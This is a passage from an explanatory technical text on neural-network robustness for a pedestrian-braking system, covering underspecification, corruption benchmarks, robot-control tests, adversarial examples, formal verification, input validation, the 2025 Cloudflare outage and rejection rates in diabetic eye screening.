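| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' accuracy varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Choosing the copy that did best on ordinary images would not have helped, because accuracy on those images showed no reliable correlation with accuracy on the corrupted ones. Copies with similar average accuracy can also give different answers for the same image. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on about 25% of ordinary photographs in the categories that ObjectNet covers, and on 51% of the ObjectNet photographs.

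D'Amour and colleagues repeated the exercise with ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' AUROC varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with the new camera could not have used the standard test results to tell these two copies apart.

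Underspecification needs a different remedy from some other shortcuts. In one skin-cancer dataset, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so the model with the best test score had to use them, and only different data would remove that advantage. With underspecification, several models score equally well, and one of them may already behave as intended. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend testing directly for each behaviour the application needs.

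### Why confidence can stay high

A network's confidence may not drop on an unfamiliar input. A simplified person detector shows why. Suppose its last layer uses a single feature *h*, which measures how strongly an image region resembles an upright figure, and calculates the confidence that the region contains a person as 1/(1 + e^(−2*h*)). In the training images, *h* is around 2 for people and around −2 for background.

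A typical pedestrian in the training data then gets a confidence of 98%. If an odd roadside sculpture produces an *h* of 5, beyond anything in the training data, it gets a higher confidence, 99.995%. This is because the formula uses only the distance of *h* from the dividing line at zero, not its distance from the training examples.

The same can happen on the other side of the line. A person lying in the road might produce an *h* of −3 and a confidence of 0.2%, far below SMIRK's cut-off, so its software would discard the box. Real networks combine many features, and their scores don't always grow this way, but ordinary training includes no term that lowers confidence as inputs become less familiar.

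### Image corruptions, then and now

D'Amour and colleagues took the altered images in their tests from ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created this dataset in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, snow, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. All are everyday disturbances, unlike the worst-case changes an attacker might search for.

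For each corruption, the benchmark adds up a network's error rates at the five levels and divides the sum by that of AlexNet, an early deep network. The final score is the average of the 15 ratios, multiplied by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, which is 23% lower than AlexNet, while its error rate on clean photographs was 45% lower (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption raised the newer networks' error rates about as much as AlexNet's. The newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they did better on all images.

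Recent models have improved far more. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a score of 19.6 on ImageNet-C for a vision model with seven billion parameters. If that score uses the same AlexNet scale, the model makes about a quarter as many errors on corrupted images as ResNet-50. Its accuracy on ObjectNet is 79%, compared with the 26% that D'Amour and colleagues measured for ResNet-50.

Some of this progress may come from models having seen similar distortions in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the huge image collections used to train recent models already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so ImageNet-C no longer tests these models on anything new. They created six artificial distortions that are rare even on the web. In a test with 16 categories, one large model recognised 99.8% of undistorted images. Its accuracy fell to 45.2% when each image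 was rebuilt as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and to 24.6% when patches of other images partly covered it.

After further training on distorted images, the same model recognised 67.4% of the stickered ones, so the stickers had not simply hidden the objects. As the National Academies note, bad weather can make the camera signal itself ambiguous, and more training can't restore information that never reached the sensor. In fog, more training can help a car's network detect a person only if the person is still visible in the image and the network has not yet learned to use that visual information.

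Li and colleagues also tested 19 people. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, and the best model did far better on stickers. But models and people tended to fail on different images. Agreement between their mistakes ranged from 0 to 0.4, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical mistakes. A driver who can see a pedestrian clearly therefore has little basis for assuming that the car has detected that person.

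### Robots that repeat a memorised movement

The problem affects neural networks that control movement as well as those used for recognition. Vision-language-action models, for example, take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and output the motions of a robot arm. Researchers usually test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, where many models succeed more than 90% of the time.

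LIBERO's test tasks, however, are almost the same as its training tasks, with objects shifted too slightly for a person to notice. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes. When they replaced the bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot moved almost the same way as before. Two of the three models tested, OpenVLA and π0, failed every time an object was moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator. For the newer π0.5, the limit was about 0.4 units.

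Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a larger test, *LIBERO-Plus*, with 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks. They moved the camera, started the arm in a different pose, reworded the instructions, and changed the lighting, background, image noise and arrangement of objects. *StellaVLA* (2026) reports results on the same test for a newer model, which was also not trained on the altered tasks.

| Success rate | Original tasks | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Lighting changed |
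|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% |
| StellaVLA | 98.8% | 70.5% | 74.8% | 95.7% |

StellaVLA averages 85.1% over all the altered tasks, so the gap has narrowed considerably. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes a system that does worse overall and has different weaknesses. It scores 77.2% with a moved camera but only 53.5% under changed lighting, which the paper attributes to overfitting to the light and colour of the training images. Small differences between published scores deserve little weight because, according to *Flex-π* (2026), the released test code wrongly added details such as camera identifiers to instructions that should have stayed the same.

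A model can also appear robust because it ignores an input. Rewording the instructions barely affected the performance of OpenVLA-OFT, a robot-control model, so Fei and colleagues tried deleting them. On one group of tasks, its success rate hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot often still went for the original object.

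*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these tests, covers seven models and 93,800 simulated runs. It adds faults in the robot's own position readings and delays in its commands. The models' success rates fell from 79% to 97% on undisturbed tasks to an average of 40% to 63% across 22 kinds of disturbance. Blocking part of the camera's view lowered success rates the most. The models also failed in different ways. One model, π0.5, kept 67% of its normal success rate with mild motion blur but only 0.5% with strong blur. Another, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% at every level, so the two would have looked about equally robust in a test with only mild blur.

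### Do larger models and more varied data solve the problem?

The strongest evidence that neural networks have become better at handling unfamiliar inputs comes from image recognition. In D'Amour and colleagues' tests, BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every altered set, and five times as accurate under motion blur. Object detection, which is closer to what a pedestrian-braking system does, has improved too. A detector built on the *DINOv3* model scored a mean average precision (mAP) of 65.6 on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, and 66.4 on COCO-O, which has the same kinds of object under six kinds of distribution shift. The two sets may not be equally difficult in other respects, but the detector shows no sign of the sharp drop in accuracy common in older networks.

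Robot models also benefit from more data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) found that errors in predicting movements on unseen recordings fell as training data grew, and concluded that data volume limits further progress more than model size does. *CogACT2* (2026) reports that broad initial training helped most under distribution shift.

But the gains depend on what the added data contain. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 extra demonstrations with varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a different starting pose. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026), adding recordings from other kinds of robot to the training data lowered the success rate to 73.8%, and adding simulated recordings lowered it further to 72.1%. Even so, every model with this kind of initial training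 did much better in tests on real robots than one without it.

Scale does not remove the role of chance either. BiT's copies differed from one another less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images, but more than twice as much on images with altered contrast. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that even very large datasets retain systematic biases that a network can use as shortcuts. Later results give less reason to expect failure on ordinary blur or noise, but Li and colleagues used stickers to show that a model can be nearly perfect on clean images and still fail on a distortion absent from its training data.

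For the pedestrian brake, more night images would probably be well worth collecting. If they cut the night-time miss rate from 10% to 2%, the overall rate would fall from 4.6% to 1.4% for the customer who meets 40% of pedestrians after dark. That figure still wouldn't show how well the brake detects a person in a reflective cape on a snow-covered road, unless the developers had tested for that too.

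## Why can small changes to an input change the output?

A network can also fail on an image that looks the same to a person as one it handles correctly. If someone changes thousands of pixels very slightly, each in a carefully chosen direction, the network's answer may change completely. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

Suppose a network *f* gives the correct answer *y* for an input *x*. An adversarial example is an input *x* + *δ* for which

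‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* and *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*

Here *δ* is the perturbation, a list of changes to the pixel values, and *ε* is the limit on its size. Two common measures of size are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ₂ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The most studied limit is an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, which means that no colour value on a scale from 0 to 255 may change by more than 8, about 3% of the range.

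### How tiny changes add up

The simplified person detector in the last section calculated its confidence as 1/(1 + e^(−2*h*)). Suppose *h* is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. For one image of a pedestrian, *h* is 2, so the confidence is 98%.

An attacker now darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.03 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers *h* by only 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, but 10,000 of them lower it by 3, to −1. The confidence is now 12%, so software with SMIRK's cut-off would discard the box. In an image of 100 pixels, the same attack would lower *h* by only 0.03.

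Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets brighter or darker, *h* typically changes by 0.0003 × √10,000 = 0.03, a hundredth of the change the attacker caused.

Real networks behave roughly linearly over a small enough change in the input, although they are not linear overall. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard attack, projected gradient descent. The attack starts from a small random perturbation of the image. It calculates whether raising each pixel's value would increase the network's loss, moves every pixel one small step in the direction that increases the loss, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. It then repeats the process from the new image.

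### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training runs this attack on the training images and teaches the network to answer correctly anyway. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, while adversarial training lowers the average of the worst losses within the limit:

(1/*n*) × [max *L*(*f*(*x*₁ + *δ*₁), *y*₁) + … + max *L*(*f*(*x*ₙ + *δ*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

Each maximum is over all perturbations no larger than *ε*. The attack only approximates that maximum, so the trained network is not guaranteed to be robust. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the usual ten-step attack makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation.

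The public leaderboard RobustBench tracks robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. It tests networks with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, some of which have full access to the network's parameters. The National Academies wrote in 2025 that robust accuracy had not risen much beyond 70%. The leading model now scores 75.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on changes to the image.

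*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 robust models on the leaderboard with networks trained in the ordinary way. The table shows the most robust model in each test. The last column gives the best accuracy of any ordinary network on unaltered images.

| Dataset and limit | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
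| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Part of the gap between the last two columns comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, the average loss in accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ₂ limit to 17.5 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, where every design had an exact match, the average loss was 8.5 points.

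Progress has been slow. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes a more recent training method that raised a smaller network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 67.3% to 67.9%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% with a network trained on 300 million synthetic images. From these results, they estimated that matching human performance would take around 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

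They also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. In a small test, people did no better than that on the attacked images, because the attack had changed about a tenth of them so much that the original label no longer fitted. A perfect score on this benchmark is therefore not a sensible target.

### Stickers on road signs

An attacker without access to a car's camera can still alter its images by putting a sticker on a road sign. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sticker attacks on four car models from leading brands in the United States. The stickers were meant to keep the cars from detecting stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Because manufacturers keep their networks secret, the researchers designed the stickers to fool publicly available networks and tested whether they also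 fooled the cars.

The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public network. They worked reliably in the other two, so a particular car can still be very vulnerable to a particular sticker. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

One likely reason for the low rate is that the cars' software keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. A sticker therefore has to hide the sign the whole time the car could detect it. If it succeeds in 90% of frames, and the frames are independent, it hides the sign throughout 30 frames only 4% of the time. A fake sign needs to be detected only once, so if the network has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a real one in each frame, the chance of success over 30 frames is 96%. Some hiding attacks had reported success rates of 50% to 90%, but these fell to 6.6%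 or less when Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, even though the attacker knew the network's parameters.

Other attacks depend on the light. In *ITPATCH*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) painted signs with fluorescent ink that stays invisible until the attacker shines an ultraviolet lamp on it. They report a success rate of 98.31% in low light.

### What formal verification proves

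A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Formal verification can prove this for a stated range of inputs, because it calculates limits on the output for every input in that range.

For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0.4 and 0.6. It calculates *a* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and *b* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, and reports a person if *b* − *a* − 0.7 is positive. Since *a* is at most 0.2 and *b* is at least 0.8, the output is at least 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.1. This bound doesn't show whether the network always reports a person, because *a* and *b* may never take those values together.

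The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If *x*₁ is larger than *x*₂, then *b* − *a* equals 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.8. Otherwise *a* is zero and *b* is at least 0.8. The output is at least 0.1 in both cases, so the network reports a person for every permitted input.

Each unit of the form max(0, …) can double the number of cases a verifier has to check, so a network with 300 of them could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Modern verifiers calculate tighter limits to avoid most of this splitting into cases, but network size remains the main obstacle.

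The best-known early example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its experimental neural version has 45 networks, each with 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers about the unmanned aircraft and another aircraft, such as the distance between them, and scores five possible turn advisories. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should satisfy. A property might require that a network never advise flying straight on when the other aircraft is close and dead ahead.

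Checking these properties originally took between seconds and days, and some checks never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the annual contest for verifiers now allows 116 seconds per check. The software company MathWorks includes a worked example of the task, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, in one of its products.

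α,β-CROWN won the 2026 contest, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, solved 3,108. Verifiers can have bugs too, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94 results that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample.

The contest's image classifiers had up to 7.4 million parameters, except for one with 138 million, though some of the problems for that network changed only a single pixel. The contest's object detector was a cut-down version of YOLO, the family that SMIRK's network belongs to, and used images of 52 by 52 pixels. SMIRK's frames have more than 130 times as many pixels. The perturbations can also be tiny. One set of problems concerns whether a classifier's output stays the same when an indoor robot's camera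 moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre.

Proven robustness is also far lower than robustness measured by attacks. Ladner and colleagues list networks trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, with input changes limited to 8/255, the best had a proven accuracy of 35.5% and classified only 57.2% of unaltered images correctly. With a limit of 2/255, the best proven accuracy was 66.0%. Across six such networks, the verifier neither proved nor disproved robustness within 1,000 seconds for 2,994 of 60,000 images.

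A property for ACAS Xu can cover a whole region of possible encounters because each input has a physical meaning. Nobody can specify the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so proofs for image networks cover only images very similar to particular photographs. Even a complete proof about a collision-avoidance network covers only the network's advice and doesn't show that the aircraft will stay apart. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki et al., 2026) describes a separate contest for verifying a network together with the system it controls.

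### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size because it uses only the network's outputs. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this vote rather than to the network's answer on the original image.

Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*_A the probability of the most common answer and *p*_B the probability of the runner-up. The vote stays the same for every perturbation whose ℓ₂ norm is smaller than

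*R* = (*σ*/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. The formula works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily, so the vote can't differ much between them.

With *σ* = 0.25, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, *R* is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a change of 8/255 to each has an ℓ₂ norm of 1.74, more than five times the guaranteed radius. More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes the images harder to recognise.

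The software can only estimate the two probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. The method is also slow. A pedestrian-braking system that processed ten frames a second and made 1,000 noisy copies of each would have to run its network 10,000 times a second.

### Does this matter without an attacker?

Sceptics argue that adversarial examples are a security problem and have little to do with accidents. In the linear detector above, random changes had a hundredth of the effect of deliberate ones. Rain or sensor noise would do as much harm only if it happened to match the pattern of weights. Even stickers designed to cause errors mostly failed on real cars.

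Adversarial training also has the drawback of lowering accuracy on unaltered images, which matters most when attacks are rare. The most robust ImageNet model correctly classifies 78.8% of unaltered images and 62.1% of attacked ones. If the best ordinary network classifies 91% and 0% correctly, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than 16% of images are attacked. However, this calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, while an attacker would target images where a mistake is dangerous, such as a stop sign at a busy junction.

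The opposing view is that adversarial examples reveal the same weakness as noise and blur. RobustBench cites studies in which adversarial robustness helped against kinds of perturbation not used in training. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes attacks on road signs that look like rust, snow or shadows, which also occur naturally.

Geometry supports this view for noise. Suppose a linear detector receives a 10,000-pixel image of a pedestrian with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to each pixel, and it misses the pedestrian in 1% of noisy copies. The boundary between "person" and "no person" must then be 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.23 from the clean image in ℓ₂ distance. A typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √10,000 = 10 away. The nearest adversarial example is therefore over 40 times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy copy is, and it lies across the same boundary as the random failures.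 Moving that boundary further from the clean image would reduce both kinds of error.

But by the same geometry, a nearby adversarial example need not mean frequent failures. If the boundary were 0.5 away, noise would cause a miss in about one of every 3.5 million copies, yet an attacker could still cause one with a change only a twentieth the size of typical noise. Measuring robust accuracy is thus a poor substitute for testing a pedestrian brake on the noise and blur its camera will produce. Robust accuracy is even less informative about fog or a person lying in the road, which change an image by far more than 8/255.

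## What should be checked before an input reaches the model?

Input validation means checking an input against rules that engineers wrote in advance, and refusing or replacing it if it breaks one. The check runs before the model does, so it doesn't depend on how the network works. For example, checking that a frame is less than 150 milliseconds old takes two clock readings and a subtraction, whatever the frame shows. Rules like this can stop many of the pipeline faults described earlier, such as missing fields, wrong units and late images. They are much less effective when a clear, well-formed image shows something the network never learned to recognise.

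### Five layers of rules

The table shows five layers of checks for the pedestrian brake, with thresholds chosen for illustration.

| Layer | Rule | Catches | Lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format, type and count | A frame has 360,960 pixels with three colour values each | A frame cut short in transmission | Swapped red and blue values |
| Range and units | Colour values lie between 0 and 1, and distances between 0 and 200 metres | Colour values on a scale of 0 to 255 | A distance of 164 that is really in feet |
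| Freshness and order | A frame is at most 150 milliseconds old, and its number is one higher than the last | A late or skipped frame | An old frame with a new timestamp and number |
| Plausibility and agreement | The distance to an object shrinks at a rate that fits the car's speed, and camera and radar agree | A distance in feet | An error that affects both sensors alike |
| Image quality | Every part of the frame is bright and sharp enough | Mud on the lens | A sharp image of an unfamiliar object |

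A range rule can catch missing values only if they can be told apart from real ones. When the brake's software replaces a lost speed message with zero, a range rule can't detect the loss, because zero is a normal speed for a car. The software should instead pass on an explicit "no data" mark, which a rule can reject. A minimum of zero would have stopped the -1 in the Google outage, provided valid values of that feature were never negative.

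Plausibility rules compare a value with earlier values or with other measurements, so they can catch errors that fall inside the permitted range. A drop from 70 km/h to zero between two frames would mean a deceleration of 194 metres per second squared. This is about 20 times the deceleration of hard braking on a dry road, so the software can reject the zero.

The same reasoning reveals when a distance is in feet rather than metres. At 70 km/h, a car moves 1.94 metres closer to a stationary person every tenth of a second. If the software receives the distance in feet but treats it as metres, the value falls by 6.4, which implies a closing speed of 64 metres per second when the speed measured at the wheels is 19. A walking pedestrian could explain a difference of one or two metres per second, but not 45.

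Comparing sensors is less conclusive. If the radar puts an object at 50 metres and the camera software puts it at 164, one of them is wrong, but the comparison can't show which. A third measurement could identify the faulty one by agreeing with the other, unless two of the sensors share the fault, for example because they use the same clock.

A timestamp can reveal a stuck frame only if the camera adds it at the moment of capture. If a program adds it later, every copy of an old frame looks new. The software can also compare consecutive frames. Electronic noise makes them differ slightly even when the car is parked, so two identical frames almost certainly mean that something is stuck.

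Quality rules are the hardest to set. A minimum brightness suits SMIRK, which is meant for clear daylight, and would catch a nearly black frame caused by a wrong camera setting. In a car that also drives at night, the same rule could reject normal frames from an unlit country road. The average brightness of the whole image can also look normal while low sun washes out the corner where a person is standing, so the software has to measure each part of the frame separately.

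### The Cloudflare outage

A rule also needs a planned response for when an input breaks it. On 18 November 2025, a failed size check stopped much of the traffic through Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between websites and their visitors. The system was not safety-critical, but the same chain of events could occur in any system that feeds data to a model, and Cloudflare (2025) describes it in unusual detail.

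Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score every request by whether it seems to come from a person or a bot (an automated program). The model relies on a file that lists its input features. Every five minutes, a database query produced a new version of this file, and Cloudflare's software sent it to machines across its entire network.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database permissions so that users could see the details of some underlying tables. The query selected a table's columns by table name without specifying a database. It had always returned one set of columns, but after the change it also returned the underlying copies, which filled the file with duplicate rows.

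The software that handles each request, called a proxy, reserved memory for at most 200 features. That seemed generous, since the model used about 60, but the new file contained more than 200. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size and does not explain how about 60 features became more than 200.)

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy to a new one, and the two failed differently. The new proxy detected that the file was too large, but its programmers had written the next step as if this error could never occur, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The old proxy kept running and gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots turned away many real visitors, while the other customers noticed nothing. A pedestrian brake would fail like the old proxy if its network returned an empty list of boxes whenever a settings file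 failed to load.

The fault was hard to diagnose because the network kept recovering and failing again. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so the file generated every five minutes could be good or bad. The engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also happened to go down. Customers' traffic was failing by 11:28. The engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24 and had a good one in place worldwide by 14:30, though some services took until 17:06 to recover. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring service, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected.

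A rule that no feature may appear twice would have caught the fault where it arose. Cloudflare had not checked the file this way when it came from its own database, and one of its first promises was to check such files as strictly as input from users. A second outage on 5 December, which hit 28% of the applications on the network for about 25 minutes, had a similar cause. According to Cloudflare (2026), the code in both cases "assumed inputs would always be valid". Both changes had also reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare released new software in stages and watched for errors at each one, but it had not done the same for configuration data.

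By May 2026, Cloudflare had extended staged releases to most configuration changes. A machine that receives an unreadable file now keeps using the last good one, an approach the company calls "fail stale". If there is no good file, the software either lets traffic through with reduced functions or blocks it, whichever is less harmful for that product. For bot detection, Cloudflare chose to let traffic through.

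Keeping the last good version would also suit some of the pedestrian brake's inputs, such as a file describing the camera's lens, which rarely changes. It would be dangerous for camera frames, because reusing the last good frame would recreate the stuck-frame fault described earlier. Each input therefore needs its own limit on how long the car may reuse an old value, and the car needs a fallback for when that time runs out.

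### Schemas for batches of data

A car has to check each frame as it arrives, but a team that retrains a model can check a whole day's data at once. Zinkevich and colleagues, who described the -1 outage, built a system at Google to do this. It uses a schema, a written description of what correct data look like. For each feature, the schema can specify the type, the permitted values and the share of examples that must have a value. The software drafts the schema from existing data, and engineers correct it and keep it under version control, like code.

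When new data don't match the schema, the software raises an alert, and an engineer decides whether the data or the schema is wrong. If a hospital opens a new ward, the ward's code is correct but missing from the schema, so the engineer adds it. At Google, 6% of more than 700 pipelines had a missing feature column, and engineers fixed 53% of these cases. The unfixed cases may include columns the model didn't need and alerts nobody acted on.

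A batch can also satisfy every rule about individual values and still have the wrong mixture of them. To detect this, Zinkevich and colleagues compare how often each value occurs in two batches. If value *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the old batch and *q*ᵢ of the new one, the distance between the batches is

*d* = max |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

This measure is the largest change in any single value's share. An engineer without statistical training can set a limit on it, such as "no value's share may change by more than one percentage point".

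Standard statistical tests instead check whether chance alone could explain the difference. With enough data, they detect differences too small to matter. Suppose a car manufacturer collects a million images a week, and the share taken at night rises from 8.0% to 8.1%. A chi-square test, a standard way to compare such counts, would normally raise an alarm, because the probability of a difference this large arising by chance is less than 1%. With 10,000 images a week, the same rise would look like chance, although the distance *d* is 0.001 in both cases.

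But the distance is insensitive to rare values, which matters for safety. If children appear in 0.5% of the images and a fault removes all of them, *d* is only 0.005, below a limit of one percentage point. Engineers would need a separate rule for every rare group the data must contain, such as a minimum number of images of children.

### False alarms and GATE

Too many alerts can make a checking system useless. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes recommendation models at Meta with tens of thousands of features. Corrupted data still got through the existing schema checks. Engineers had also tried an earlier tool that required them to tune the alarm thresholds by hand, but they eventually abandoned it.

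Some false alarms came from ordinary variation. People use an app differently at weekends, so a system that compares Saturday with Friday raises an alarm every week. Many features also measure nearly the same thing, such as whether someone watched a video for one, two or five seconds, so a single change can set off an alert for each.

Shankar and colleagues designed a method called GATE to reduce both kinds of false alarm. It summarises each day's data with six statistics per feature, including the average, the number of different values and the share of entries that are not missing. It expresses each statistic as a number of standard deviations from its average over the previous week. Then it groups features that tend to move together, averages their scores, and compares the day with the most similar earlier days, so a Saturday can be matched with other Saturdays. GATE raises an alert if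 even the closest matches are very different from the current day.

The researchers tested GATE on a month of data from each of two pipelines. A day counted as bad if the model's predictions got clearly worse or clicks fell sharply. They set the alarm threshold to catch 90% of bad days and measured precision, the share of alerts that were correct. GATE's precision was 2.9 times that of an existing method on one pipeline and 1.3 times on the other, an average of 2.1. The pipeline with the larger gain had only about 5 to 10 bad days, depending on how strictly the researchers defined them. On the other pipeline, roughly half the days were bad, which left less room for false alarms.

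GATE also helped engineers find a fault they had spent several days looking for. One model had more than 10,000 features, and most of them had at least one unusual statistic. The most unusual group was mostly audio features, which pointed to a bug in the app's sound.

The method needs at least a week of data before its alerts are useful, and it checks a full day's data at a time. A car manufacturer could use it to avoid retraining a pedestrian detector on corrupted images, but it could not check each frame before the detector in a moving car processes it.

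### The cost of refusing an input

Rejecting a bad input makes a system safer only if what happens next is better than letting the model process it. Some of the best evidence on this comes from eye screening, where researchers have counted the rejections and followed some of the patients. Diabetes can cause diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and early treatment can prevent blindness. Google developed a neural network designed to detect this damage in photographs, along with a quality check that rejects photographs it rates as too poor to assess.

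Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed the system in 11 clinics in Thailand and interviewed the nurses who used it. They found that photographs taken in busy clinics did not always meet the system's quality thresholds. According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an MIT Technology Review article about the study, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose photographs failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease.

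The rejection rate in India was similar several years later. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) covers photographs of 4,537 patients from 45 sites. Google's system rejected 20.9% of them as ungradable for retinopathy, while a panel of eye specialists rejected only 13.1%. The system rejected more because its developers set a strict threshold to give the diagnostic network better images. The paper notes that each clinic could in principle adjust this threshold.

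A looser check can let a model report "no disease" from an image that offers little evidence for it. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, tested a different company's system at a health centre in Punjab. Human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, but the system accepted 46 of those 50, including all 21 that had cataracts, which cloud the lens and can hide the back of the eye.

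Brant and colleagues report that Google's system detected 97.0% of severe cases in India, but that figure covers only gradable photographs. Patients with ungradable ones were referred to a specialist, which is a sensible precaution if they go. In Punjab, Duggal and colleagues tried to phone 64 patients referred by their screening programme. They reached 28, of whom only 9 had followed the advice. Many of the others said they had not gone because of the harvest. These patients had been referred for suspected disease, so people referred only because of a blurred photograph might be even less likely to go.

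Refusals are also more common in some groups than others. Google's system refused 32.5% of patients over 60 in India, compared with 14.9% of younger ones. In the British research database studied in *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading*, people with ungradable images were older, poorer, more often ill and less likely to be White than the rest. Accuracy measured on accepted images therefore applies to a younger and healthier group than the one that came for screening.

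It is less clear that refused patients have worse eye disease. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first images were ungradable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% had ungradable images again. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* included 799 American Indian and Alaska Native patients who had a full eye examination after an ungradable image. Sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among them than among other patients.

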